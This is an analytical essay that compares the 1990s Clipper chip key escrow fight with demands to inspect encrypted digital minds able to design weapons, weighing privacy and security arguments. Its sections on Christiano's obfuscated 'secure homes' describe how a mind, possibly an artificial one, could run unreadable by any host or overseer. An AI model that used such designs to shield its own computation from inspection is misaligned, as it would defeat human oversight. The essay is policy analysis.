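# Does the case against key escrow protect encrypted minds that could design weapons?

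## Key escrow in the 1990s and what an encrypted mind would be

In the 1990s the US government tried to introduce key escrow, which would have kept a spare key to encrypted communications, but it abandoned the effort. Privacy advocates cite that failure against anyone who would demand to read a mind that runs as software. Security advocates answer that an encrypted mind, unlike an encrypted message, can design a weapon. A compromise proposal is limited inspection, a check that answers a few fixed questions about a mind and reveals nothing else.

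A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated human or an artificial one. An encrypted mind is a digital mind whose running state neither the owner of the hardware nor any overseer can read. An overseer is whoever claims the authority to inspect what runs on computers, whether a state, an international body, or the company that hosts the machines. Weapon design here means specifying a weapon that could kill many people or disable vital systems, as distinct from building it. Hardly anyone has compared encrypted minds with the 1990s key escrow debate at length in print, so a reader has to reconstruct parts of each position from writing on encryption and writing on digital minds, which rarely overlap.

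### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone who holds a secret number, the key, can unscramble it. The scrambling method is called a cipher, and against a good one an eavesdropper can do little better than try every possible key. Each bit added to a key's length doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual American cipher of the time, had a 56-bit key. Clipper's key was 80 bits long, which allows about 1.2 × 10^24 keys, some 17 million times as many as DES. At the start of an encrypted phone call, the two devices agree on a new key for that call, called the session key, and use it in both directions.

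In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. This worried officials, because a wiretap on an encrypted call would pick up only noise. Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, hurriedly designed a cipher system with a way in for wiretappers. He writes that the government persuaded AT&T to rebuild its product around that system, promising to buy a large number at over $1,000 each.

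The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993. Its proposal was the best-known episode of the crypto wars, the disputes since the 1970s over whether governments may limit or read strong encryption. Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key to encrypted data and releases it on lawful request. Key escrow is one kind of exceptional access, meaning any built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a voluntary compromise. The administration would not prohibit encryption outright, but it declined to say that every American had a right to unbreakable commercial encryption.

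The most detailed public description comes from two insiders, Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so theirs is a friendly account, though a precise one. Before a chip went into a telephone device, a secure facility loaded it with a serial number, an 80-bit key that belonged to that chip alone (the unit key) and another 80-bit key that all the chips shared (the family key). Neither key encrypted the conversation. Their job was to protect a small package that the chip sent along with every call, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It was 128 bits long:

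| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | To identify the chip whose unit key the police would need |
| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 bits | To give the police the key to the call once they had the unit key |
| Checksum, a short number computed from other data so that tampering shows | 16 bits | To let the receiving chip reject a false field |

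The chip encrypted all 128 bits once more under the family key before sending them. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had accepted a valid access field, and this rule tied the cipher to the escrow. The NSA kept the cipher secret for the same reason. If it had been public, anyone could have built a version with the strong cipher and no access field.

No single office held the unit keys. When the facility made a key, it also drew a random 80-bit number as the first share. It computed the second share from the key and the first share by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the first share is 0110, the second share is 1101, and the exclusive-or of the two shares gives back 1011. One share went to NIST and the other to the Automated Systems Division of the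 Treasury. Each share was as long as the key, and a thief who stole one would have had just as many keys left to try as before, so the common description that each agency held half of the key understates the protection. Denning and Smid compare the arrangement to a bank vault with two combinations, each known to a different vice president.

For a wiretap the parts came together like this:

1. With legal authority for the tap, normally a court order, the police fed the encrypted call into a special computer that held the family key. It removed the outer layer of the access field and displayed the chip's serial number.
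2. The police sent that number to both agencies with a certificate of their authority, and a government attorney confirmed that the tap was lawful.
3. Officers from each agency took its share from a double-locked safe and carried it by hand, on a floppy disk, to the monitoring site.
4. The computer combined the two shares into the unit key, used the unit key to recover the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call. One chip's unit key was enough for both ends of the conversation.
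5. The police erased the unit key no later than the end of the authorised period.

The designers meant to automate the hand-carrying and cut the whole process to two hours. As of September 1994, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real case.

In principle, key escrow is targeted access, in which the authorities read one party's data after showing grounds for suspicion, as under a warrant. General monitoring means reading or checking everyone's data or computation without prior suspicion. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, Jarvis and Martin stress that the government did not intend escrow as a tool for finding suspects. People doubted that the government would keep to that. They had a technical reason, since the scheme prepared every device for reading in advance so that the police could later read a few.

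### Why the government dropped it

NIST published the design as a federal standard, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), despite many objections. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1994), 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies complained that the government had not disclosed the details of the escrow system when it proposed the standard. NIST replied that use of the standard was voluntary. This answered the civil liberties complaint but weakened the policing case, because criminals could also decline to use it.

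In 1994 Blaze found that the 16-bit checksum was too short, so a user could keep the strong cipher and bypass the escrow. NIST answered that government researchers had known of the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it would take the user substantial time and trouble. The standard drew unfavorable comments, and the product sold poorly. AT&T's telephone device was the only full commercial product built on the scheme.

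The administration did not give up at once. Export law gave it strong leverage, because encryption was classed as a munition and manufacturers needed a licence to sell it abroad. In 1996 the administration renamed the policy "key recovery", proposed that trusted private parties could hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and offered easier export of 56-bit products to companies that committed to building key recovery in. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop the idea, though it is unclear how many were sincere. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security and a member of the alliance, was attacking key recovery in the *New York Times* within a year. By the end of 1997 the policy was effectively over, and the government later relaxed the export rules. NIST did not withdraw the escrow standard until 2015.

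The privacy side wants to draw a lesson from why the 1990s push for key escrow ended. Jarvis and Martin compare four possible causes: the spread of cryptographic knowledge outside government, court challenges to the export rules, deadlock in Congress, and American technology companies' fear that foreign customers would refuse products with a key held in Washington. In early 2021 they interviewed eleven people who had been involved, on both sides, and they also drew on legal records, press reports and private archives. They conclude that the companies' fear for foreign markets was decisive and that the other causes mattered much less.

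The evidence for that is fairly good. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning, who had championed Clipper, also gave industry perhaps the largest role. Some foreign governments resisted too. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed escrow on civil liberties grounds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, though France supported the American plan and Britain did until its change of government in 1997. An OECD policy paper of May 1997 did not endorse escrow, and in October the European Commission explicitly rejected it. Without other governments' support, American firms would have been selling America's allies telephones and software that let Washington read their communications.

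The other causes look weaker. A federal judge in California had ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, but a court in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge, and McConnell recalled no mention of the cases in briefings to the President. Congress considered bills to promote escrow and bills to lift restrictions on encryption, but passed none. The policy lasted about three years after Blaze's discovery, and no interviewee named the discovery as the deciding factor.

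The evidence is still thin, because it comes from eleven people remembering events of 25 years earlier, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that some of them had reputations to protect. One of the eleven, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed outright. He thought that court rulings and public anger about privacy had brought the policy down, and that industry was not a big influence. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, agreed that the market argument was powerful but said that nobody had looked at it closely. He suggested that a seller could perhaps have left the keys for Turkish customers in Turkey, subject to Turkish courts. If so, the argument that defeated key escrow may have been wrong.

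This doesn't settle whether key escrow was a bad idea. Blaze thinks it was unworkable however well it was built, because a growing database of everyone's keys would attract thieves, and because Clipper required special hardware just as encryption was turning into nearly free software. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes technical risks and costs of such schemes, and the same group returned to the subject in 2015. These are reasons the policy deserved to fail, but on Jarvis and Martin's account it failed mostly for other reasons.

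Law enforcement had predicted serious harm if escrow lost. Blaze checked this prediction against the federal wiretap report for 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps listed, and the encryption never kept them from the evidence. He explains that the police got around it, because almost every encrypted message exists in readable form on a computer that investigators can seize, search or break into. However, these figures predate the phones and messaging services that encrypt by default. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the criminal and terrorist misuse the NSA had warned of had arrived and that its worst consequences were still to come.

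### A mind that its host cannot read

Nobody has built an encrypted mind, but *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) sketches how one might work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, wrote it as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, so it shouldn't be judged as an engineering plan. But it is specific enough to show the difficulties an overseer would face.

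Christiano is concerned with protecting the mind. If a digital person does not control the hardware they run on, whoever does could copy their code and run it many times in horrible conditions. He proposes placing the person in a "home", a private virtual environment that the person controls, and then obfuscating the person and home together. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that others can run it but cannot figure out how it works. Christiano relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a given obfuscated version came from.

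Obfuscation in this form works on a fixed circuit, and a mind is a process that keeps running. So Christiano describes the mind as a circuit C that someone applies over and over. At step t it takes the mind's current state and an input, and produces the next state and an output:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

The host receives an obfuscated "controller" containing a secret key, and receives the state S[t] only in encrypted form. Each time the host feeds in the encrypted state and a new input, the controller checks its own signature on the state, decrypts the state, applies C, encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it with the output. The thoughts are readable only inside the controller, where the host cannot look. If the host changes even one bit of the stored state, the signature check fails and the controller stops.

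With Clipper, two agencies each held a share of every unit key, and the shares could be combined under a court order. In Christiano's scheme, only the controller has the key, so there is no escrow agent to serve with a warrant. The encrypted mind can also hold encrypted conversations with people outside, which the host cannot read either. Some AI services already hide users' data from the host, but they do not give a mind an encrypted state of its own.

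The host still has some crude powers. It can pause or delete the program. It can also save a snapshot and rerun the mind from that point as often as it likes. Christiano takes this seriously as a form of attack, because an adversary could try a billion different inputs on the same snapshot until one drew the wanted response. The adversary might even persuade the mind to hand over its own source code this way. As a fix for the reruns, he suggests a small tamper-resistant device that signs each input together with a running count, so that the controller can reject any input with the wrong count. He also outlines a version that uses quantum computers and gives it at least an 85% chance of working. Neither protects against deletion, and the whole construction fails if somebody breaks the cryptography or finds a bug in the home's software.

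Obfuscation also takes a lot of compute, meaning processing hardware and running time. Christiano puts the slowdown from obfuscating everything closer to ten billion times than to ten, which rules it out. He proposes obfuscating only the controller and doing most of the work under homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting them. In a toy version, suppose you want a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. You add secret numbers to them, 100 and 230, and send 105 and 237. The stranger returns the sum, 342, and you subtract 330 to get 12. A fully homomorphic scheme can also handle multiplication, and therefore any program, but slowly. Christiano guesses that the slowdown might settle at a hundred to a thousand times. Other methods, in which the host does most of the work and proves to the controller that it did it correctly, might need much less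 compute, provided the work stays private.

Christiano would not be surprised if encryption multiplied the computing needed to run a mind by 2 overall, and he finds a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible too. These are one person's guesses from 2021, nobody has measured the overhead on a mind, and the range is wide enough to change the whole dispute. At a factor of 2, an encrypted mind uses as much compute as two ordinary ones. At 10,000, a machine that could run the unencrypted mind at normal human speed would need about 27 years to run one day of its thought. Christiano expects the overhead to fall far enough for some digital people to run encrypted, but probably never far enough for most.

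The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a conscious encrypted mind is probably possible. She starts from a thought experiment that she credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a conscious digital mind is encrypted and the key is left beside the computer. The encryption hides nothing in practice, so it would be odd if it had ended the consciousness. Suppose the key is then moved gradually until it is a light-year away, and finally destroyed. The computation itself never changes, so there is no good reason to say that the experience stopped at any point. Anyone who denies that digital computers can be conscious will reject the starting premise. The privacy case needs something like this conclusion, at least where it appeals to the mind's own interests and not only to its owner's. The fear about weapons does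 not depend on it, since an encrypted program with no experiences could produce the same design.

### How an argument by analogy works

The privacy advocates' use of Clipper is an argument by analogy. In such an argument, two cases share some features, and we infer that a further feature of the first case, the source, probably belongs to the second, the target, too. Here the source is encrypted communication and the target is the encrypted mind. In both cases, roughly, a person has private content under strong encryption and an authority wants a built-in way to read it. The further feature is that building in such access was a mistake.

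An analogy between Clipper and encrypted minds is strong only if the features they share are the ones that produced the outcome in Clipper's case. The history of Clipper makes this hard to judge because the reasons escrow failed differ from the reasons for thinking it was a mistake. If Jarvis and Martin are right, escrow failed because American companies feared for their foreign sales, and the failure would repeat itself with digital minds only if some comparable commercial interest stood in the way. The claim that escrow was a mistake rests on other grounds, such as the danger of a large store of keys, which might apply to digital minds even without commercial opposition.

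A difference between two cases matters when it removes or changes something the conclusion depended on, and is then usually called a disanalogy. Most differences don't affect the conclusion. For example, Clipper was hardware for telephones and an encrypted mind would probably run in a data centre, but a thief would want the stored keys in either case.

Blaze says police coped with encryption because a readable copy of the message nearly always existed on some computer within their reach. In Christiano's design, the host's computer has no readable copy of the mind's state. This difference weakens the inference that investigators would cope with encrypted minds as they coped with encrypted calls. That inference is a reconstruction, since Blaze was writing about telephones and the internet. The difference does not affect his warning about key databases. That warning would apply even more strongly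 to minds if a stolen key to a mind exposed far more than a stolen key to a telephone.

Security advocates reply that a mind, unlike a message, can design a weapon. Nobody disputes this difference, but it undermines the analogy with key escrow only if the case against escrow relied on the encrypted thing being unable to act.

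## The privacy case: what escrow's failure implies for minds

The computer scientists who fought key escrow argued that building in access would make everyone less secure, whatever people chose to encrypt. They seldom claimed that encrypted messages were harmless. Privacy advocates think the same argument applies to encrypted minds, because if the damage comes from the access, it shouldn't matter much that a mind can act.

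### The experts' reasons

In 1997 Abelson and colleagues examined the engineering of key escrow, leaving aside questions of rights and politics. They found that every scheme that met the government's demands needed a covert route to the readable text and a very sensitive key, or set of keys, that somebody had to guard for a long time. This was true whether one agency held the keys or several held shares. The police also wanted fast access at any time of day, which few commercial users of encryption would need.

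Most of the group wrote again in 2015, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted data. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that such access would do more damage than in the 1990s, because far more systems now depended on encryption.

Key escrow is insecure partly because a store of keys attracts thieves. Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the US was watching. Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key right after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. An escrow agent has to keep a key that opens those old messages, and anyone who steals it can read them all.

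Complexity is another reason, because each new feature can interact with the others and create a vulnerability. Access to internet messages would have to work in the products of hundreds of thousands of developers, and it would be hard to test because the police would use it in secret. The NSA examined telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping and found security problems in every switch that manufacturers submitted. In Greece, a 2003 upgrade added wiretapping features to a Vodafone switch. Vodafone had not bought the features, so it lacked the auditing tools that went with them. Someone turned the features on and listened to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. The company noticed only when some text messages went astray, and nobody has established who did it.

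Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. Once the US has access, Britain and China will ask for it too, and a British developer whose app has Chinese users would have to decide whether to give the Chinese police access. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, makes the same point as an advocate in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024). She warns that a British law could endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile, because nobody can weaken a network in only one place.

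The burden also falls mainly on innocent people. Escrow helps the police only if nearly everyone uses it, so nearly everyone carries the risk and pays for the system. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues thought it could cost many billions of dollars. Users get almost nothing in return. If a caller loses the key to a phone call, for example, the two devices agree on a new one. The people whose messages the police most want to read can avoid escrow, for instance by buying software from a country that doesn't cooperate.

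None of these reasons depends on what a message contains. But to conclude that governments shouldn't build the access, we must also assume that they would gain little from it. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues called the likely gains for law enforcement "at best minor and tactical". If the access could stop a weapon capable of killing a million people, the same drawbacks might be worth accepting. So the privacy case depends quite heavily on whether officials have been right about how much encryption would hinder them.

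### The record of "going dark"

Officials use the phrase "going dark" for the point at which encryption leaves investigators unable to read anything. In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit predicted that within three years no more than 40% of court-ordered wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. Blaze's count from the 2010 wiretap report shows that this did not happen. The warnings looked doubtful even at the time. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a history of American encryption rules, quotes a 1994 expert panel's conclusion that the products of communications intelligence were "better than ever".

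Investigators also gained a source of evidence that hardly existed in 1992, the data that internet companies hold about their users. Whittaker argues that the government could give up control of encryption because it had also let companies watch their customers for advertising, and could then ask the companies for the data. She says she has no hard proof that officials reasoned this way. She gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska who helped her daughter get an abortion. Meta gave the police the pair's unencrypted Facebook messages, which became key evidence, and Burgess received a two-year prison sentence.

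In *The sins of the 90s* (cr.yp.to blog, 2024), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who sued the government over the export rules in the 1990s, disputes Whittaker's suggestion that freeing strong encryption made the growth of corporate databases possible. He answers that credit agencies and marketing firms were compiling dossiers in the 1960s, and that Amazon's revenue grew from under $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the export controls were still in place. He seems right that the link she draws is weak. Although they disagree about what caused the surveillance, neither doubts that companies now hold a great deal of data that governments can get.

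This record shows that officials were badly wrong once and that investigators can adapt, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters. Wiretap counts can show that encryption seldom hinders ordinary drug cases, but not how often it would hide the kind of plot that occurs once in fifty years.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

The most important recent evidence for the privacy side comes from American telephone networks. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that investigators with legal authority can tap. Like key escrow, this gives the authorities a built-in way to listen, although no agency holds keys to encrypted calls. It therefore offers a test of how well such access stays in the right hands.

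In 2024 US officials disclosed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. According to a joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that, according to a senior FBI official, most people whose records were taken in bulk were probably in the Washington area, and the hackers tried to listen to calls and read texts in a few targeted cases. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the group was known to have breached at least nine American providers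 and dozens abroad.

In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had reached the CALEA wiretap systems but said that these were not necessarily the way in. Advocates often say that this police back door let the Chinese in, but at two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had first explored other parts of the network and then moved to the wiretap system. The official would not say which intelligence systems they had reached, but noted that CALEA systems handle court orders for the surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Those orders would greatly interest a spy agency because they could reveal which of its own people the Americans had found.

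Later findings also point to weaknesses that have little to do with wiretapping. According to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, a House committee investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment in American data centres after regulators barred them, and that such links may have given the hackers an entry point. The article also mentions flaws in Fortinet equipment and Cisco routers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, including an old signalling protocol called SS7. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early scouting but not to get in.

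Salt Typhoon is good evidence that attackers want whatever access the police have and that a company can fail to protect that access, but it is much weaker evidence that the access caused the break-in.

Intruders have also got into one of the FBI's own systems. On February 17, 2026, the bureau noticed unusual activity on a system that stores the results of court-authorised surveillance, mainly records of who contacted whom, along with personal details of people under investigation. Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, reports that the intruders came in through an outside vendor and that the bureau classed the breach as a "major incident". The suspicion that China was responsible comes from unnamed officials. The Associated Press reports in *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) that in November the bureau was investigating an apparent hack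 of another national database it maintains.

Advocates would argue that an overseer who can't keep its list of suspects private is a poor choice to hold the keys to anyone's mind. A defender of escrow could answer that the system breached in February was unclassified, and that the government would guard keys more carefully, as it did when it kept Clipper's key shares in double-locked safes. But Abelson and colleagues pointed out that the demand for quick access makes it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, and an overseer worried about weapons would want quick access above all.

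### What changes when the encrypted thing is a mind

Few people have written about digital minds from the privacy side. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that technology should come before policy. To protect digital minds, it suggests encrypted multiparty computation, in which several machines run a program together without learning what it contains, and it names Christiano's secure homes as the long-term goal. Against weapons, it proposes direct defences, such as air filters and fast vaccine development for pandemics. If these worked well enough, nobody would need to read minds to prevent an attack. The weak point is the assumption that defence will keep beating attack, which the post supports mainly by observing that most times and places have been peaceful.

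The experts of 1997 and 2015 were writing about messages and stored data, so applying their reasons to minds is an extrapolation. Theft is a considerably greater worry for minds, because a Clipper unit key exposed only one telephone's calls, while read access to a mind exposes everything it remembers, including things it has never told anyone. Forward secrecy doesn't help, because a mind's present state includes its memories, and a single snapshot can reveal years of thought.

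A thief who has a mind's decrypted state and the program that runs it can run the mind, whereas a copied letter doesn't do anything. Christiano designed his scheme because of this danger. People whose message key is stolen can protect their later messages by switching to a new key. A person who has been copied has no comparable remedy, because the copy keeps working.

Someone with copies of a mind could also use them to predict and coerce the original. Christiano's device for counting inputs would stop a host from rerunning an encrypted mind, but it can't protect a decrypted copy on someone else's machine. An interrogator could try different threats on copies until one worked, then use it on the original, who wouldn't know about the rehearsals. This takes compute, and a copy predicts the original less well as their experiences diverge, but those limits might not deter an interrogator who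 needs an answer within a week.

An overseer with the keys might also be able to alter a mind. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues noted that many systems use one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone with the key can read and forge messages. Christiano's controller likewise signs every state that it encrypts. An overseer who held all of the controller's secrets could edit a belief, sign the new state and return it, and the mind would continue from that state. A designer could prevent this kind of forgery by giving the overseer only the power to decrypt, but the overseer could still copy the mind.

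Complexity might not be as serious a problem for encrypted minds. They might run on a handful of designs in a few large data centres, which would be easier to test than every messaging app in the world. But an access mechanism is extra software that attackers would have good reason to study.

The problem of jurisdiction applies to minds almost unchanged, because a digital mind can cross a border as a file. If every government could demand access to the minds on its own territory, an emulated dissident would have to avoid every data centre within reach of the government they had fled and its allies. The burden on the innocent would also grow. To read a few suspects quickly, the overseer would have to make all minds readable in advance, and innocent digital people would then risk being copied, which is worse than losing some letters. The argument that determined offenders will use something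 else is harder to judge, since a mind needs far more hardware than a message and may be harder to hide.

The advocates' case is weaker on "going dark", because the host of an encrypted mind has no readable copy for investigators to seize. Investigators could still watch what the mind buys, whom it contacts and how much compute it uses, and they could read any unencrypted messages it sends to others. That may often be enough, but there is no evidence yet because nobody has had to investigate an encrypted mind.

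### Thought and correspondence in law

Reading a mind also differs in kind from reading a letter. The writer of a letter chose what to put in it and trusted one other person with the contents. A mind's running state includes ideas the person considered and rejected, and perhaps facts about them that they don't know themselves.

Human rights law draws a similar line between correspondence and thought. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. A wiretap can therefore comply if it follows a clear law, has a judge's approval and is proportionate to a serious crime. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states limit how people manifest a religion or belief, for instance to protect public safety, but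 it provides for no limits on freedom of thought itself.

| | Article 17 (privacy and correspondence) | Article 18 (freedom of thought) |
|---|---|---|
| Interference in normal times | Allowed if it is lawful and not arbitrary | No exception |
| Suspension in a public emergency | Possible under Article 4 | Not possible |

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, confirmed this reading in its General Comment No. 22 of 1993. It added that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

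The Clipper debate was about correspondence, so both sides could accept that some lawful access was legitimate and argue about whether it was safe. Abelson and colleagues say explicitly that they don't object to lawful surveillance orders that respect human rights. If reading a digital mind counts as compelling it to reveal its thoughts, a warrant isn't enough, and even perfectly secure escrow would be unlawful. This difference between messages and minds favours privacy, because advocates can lose the engineering argument and still object to escrow.

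The argument assumes that a digital mind has rights under the covenant. The covenant's preamble derives these rights from the dignity of the human person, so an emulated human has a better claim to them than an artificial mind. The argument also assumes that the computation inside the mind counts as thought, even when it does work that a human would do on a laboratory computer or in a notebook, which police can already search with a warrant.

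An opponent can also reply that the drafters of Article 18 were thinking of minds that nobody could read or copy. They gave up very little by making the protection absolute, because police had no way to search a mind and a thought could do little harm until its owner spoke or acted. We can't infer what they would have decided about a mind that an inspector can read, or one that can finish dangerous work before it communicates with anyone. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who write on the ethics of digital minds, think that freedom of thought would need some adaptation.

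Advocates have a fairly good answer. The drafters knew that inquisitors, secret police and loyalty boards had used oaths, informers and torture to get at people's thoughts, without a machine that reads minds. A state that gives up those methods loses some information. Advocates can also say that the skull used to provide most of the protection for thought, and that people need the law more once it no longer does. This exchange is again a reconstruction. The answer shows that the drafters accepted some loss for an absolute rule, but not that they would have accepted a loss as great as a city killed by a weapon. The covenant puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to read minds, and it probably can't do more than that.

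### An overseer who can read every mind

Advocates fear the overseer as well as thieves. In Project Shamrock, telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. Lawyers at three of the companies had advised against taking part because they thought the programme illegal, according to a 1976 Senate report quoted in Bernstein's post on the cr.yp.to blog. The companies took part anyway, and the arrangement stayed secret for decades. Employees can also misuse access. Between 1996 and 2006, as Abelson and colleagues recount, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and political leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail.

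An overseer of minds could do far more harm with the same kind of access. A secret police force that reads letters learns about a protest when somebody writes about it, but one that reads minds could find people who are merely becoming unhappy. If many judges, legislators and reporters were digital minds, the overseer could also read the people whose job is to supervise it. It could learn how a judge would rule, or which official was thinking of talking to a journalist. Congress eventually investigated Shamrock, but that would have been much harder if the NSA had been able to read the investigators' thoughts.

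Requiring a warrant would help, but it would only regulate the use of a power that still extended to every mind. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 how any design could allow covert surveillance of a few suspects while preventing it for whole populations, and they left the question open. Minds pose a further problem because an overseer can keep the copies it makes. Even a government that respected the limits for twenty years could leave behind an archive of people that its successor could run.

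## The security case: a message reports a design, a mind produces one

Security advocates can accept that thieves steal keys, that overseers abuse their powers, and even that the police had little to gain from Clipper. But they think an overseer of minds would have far more to gain.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A message carries something that a mind has already worked out.
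2. Hiding a message conceals evidence, but it doesn't add to the designs that minds have already produced.
3. An encrypted mind can do the work of weapon design itself.
4. Encrypting a mind can therefore conceal the making of a new design, as well as the passing on of an old one.
5. What people can work out limits the harm that encrypted messages can conceal. For an encrypted mind, the limit is what that mind can work out, which may be far more.
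6. So even if society can live with unreadable messages, it doesn't follow that it can live with unreadable minds.

This sequence is a reconstruction, as are the claims about messages and the two limits, but the claim that a machine could design new weapons has been argued in print. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will ever find a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap way for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage to humanity. The idea is close to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis, that some future technology will probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover such recipes one day, and that a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work would greatly speed up the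 discovery. He thinks it hardly matters whether the system obeys an owner or acts for itself, because the danger comes from how much power it confers.

Nielsen presents this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. Doing so is hard partly because any route to catastrophe that a person can already describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He does give a reason to distrust the feeling that such recipes are impossible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. One objection to Nielsen's view is that science depends on facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods, so a mind that only thinks may get stuck. He partly agrees, and expects such a system to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

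Access to a group's communications is more valuable when the group could do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading them would cut the group's chance of carrying out an attack from 20% to 10%. If the worst attack the group can devise would kill 100 people, reading saves 10 lives on average. If a hidden mind has given the group a design for a weapon that would kill a million, the same cut saves 100,000. A society might put up with many stolen keys for that. The calculation leaves out that a stolen key to a mind would do more harm than a stolen key to messages.

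Encrypted messages sometimes help to produce a design as well as report one. Ten specialists in ten countries can use an encrypted channel to design something that none of them could design alone. But they could have done the same work together in a locked room, and human ability still limits what they can design.

A harder problem is that a message can carry the most dangerous design any mind has produced. Suppose a digital mind in one country designs a pathogen, and its owner sends the encrypted design to a buyer in another. Once such minds exist, messages are no longer limited to what humans can design and can conceal as much harm as the minds do, so the argument seems to justify reading messages too. Security advocates could answer that an overseer need only watch the minds, because nobody can send a design that no mind has produced. That works only if the overseer can watch every capable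 mind, and if one country refused to allow this, the dispute over key escrow for messages would start again.

### What others concluded from comparing AI with encryption

Several writers have compared AI with encryption, but they mostly ask whether governments could control AI and say much less about what a hidden system could do. Both technologies consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have very many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Some researchers on the misuse of AI have inferred that governments might default to the controls they once applied to cryptography, such as export restrictions. They meant this largely as a warning, because those controls had worked so badly. Their inference doesn't settle whether AI would do more harm than encryption.

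Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, comes closer to that question. He says encryption and generative AI both yield a non-physical product that depends on computing hardware, and both have commercial and military uses that give the US government legitimate security concerns. But he also says that encryption, unlike generative AI, began as a government technology and acquired commercial uses later, and that the national security risks of spreading encryption are "likely smaller in scale than those being considered for AI".

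Where encryption began has no bearing on whether a hidden mind is dangerous. Vermeer's judgement about scale is very nearly the security advocates' main claim, but he gives it one sentence and no argument. He also writes that scenarios of AI catastrophe are less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. Because he is discussing AI in general, we can't tell from his judgement how much of the risk comes from being unable to read the system.

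Vermeer tabulates the features that mattered most when governments tried to control four earlier technologies:

| Feature | Encryption | Genetic engineering | The internet | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers for new developers | No | No | Falling over time | Yes |
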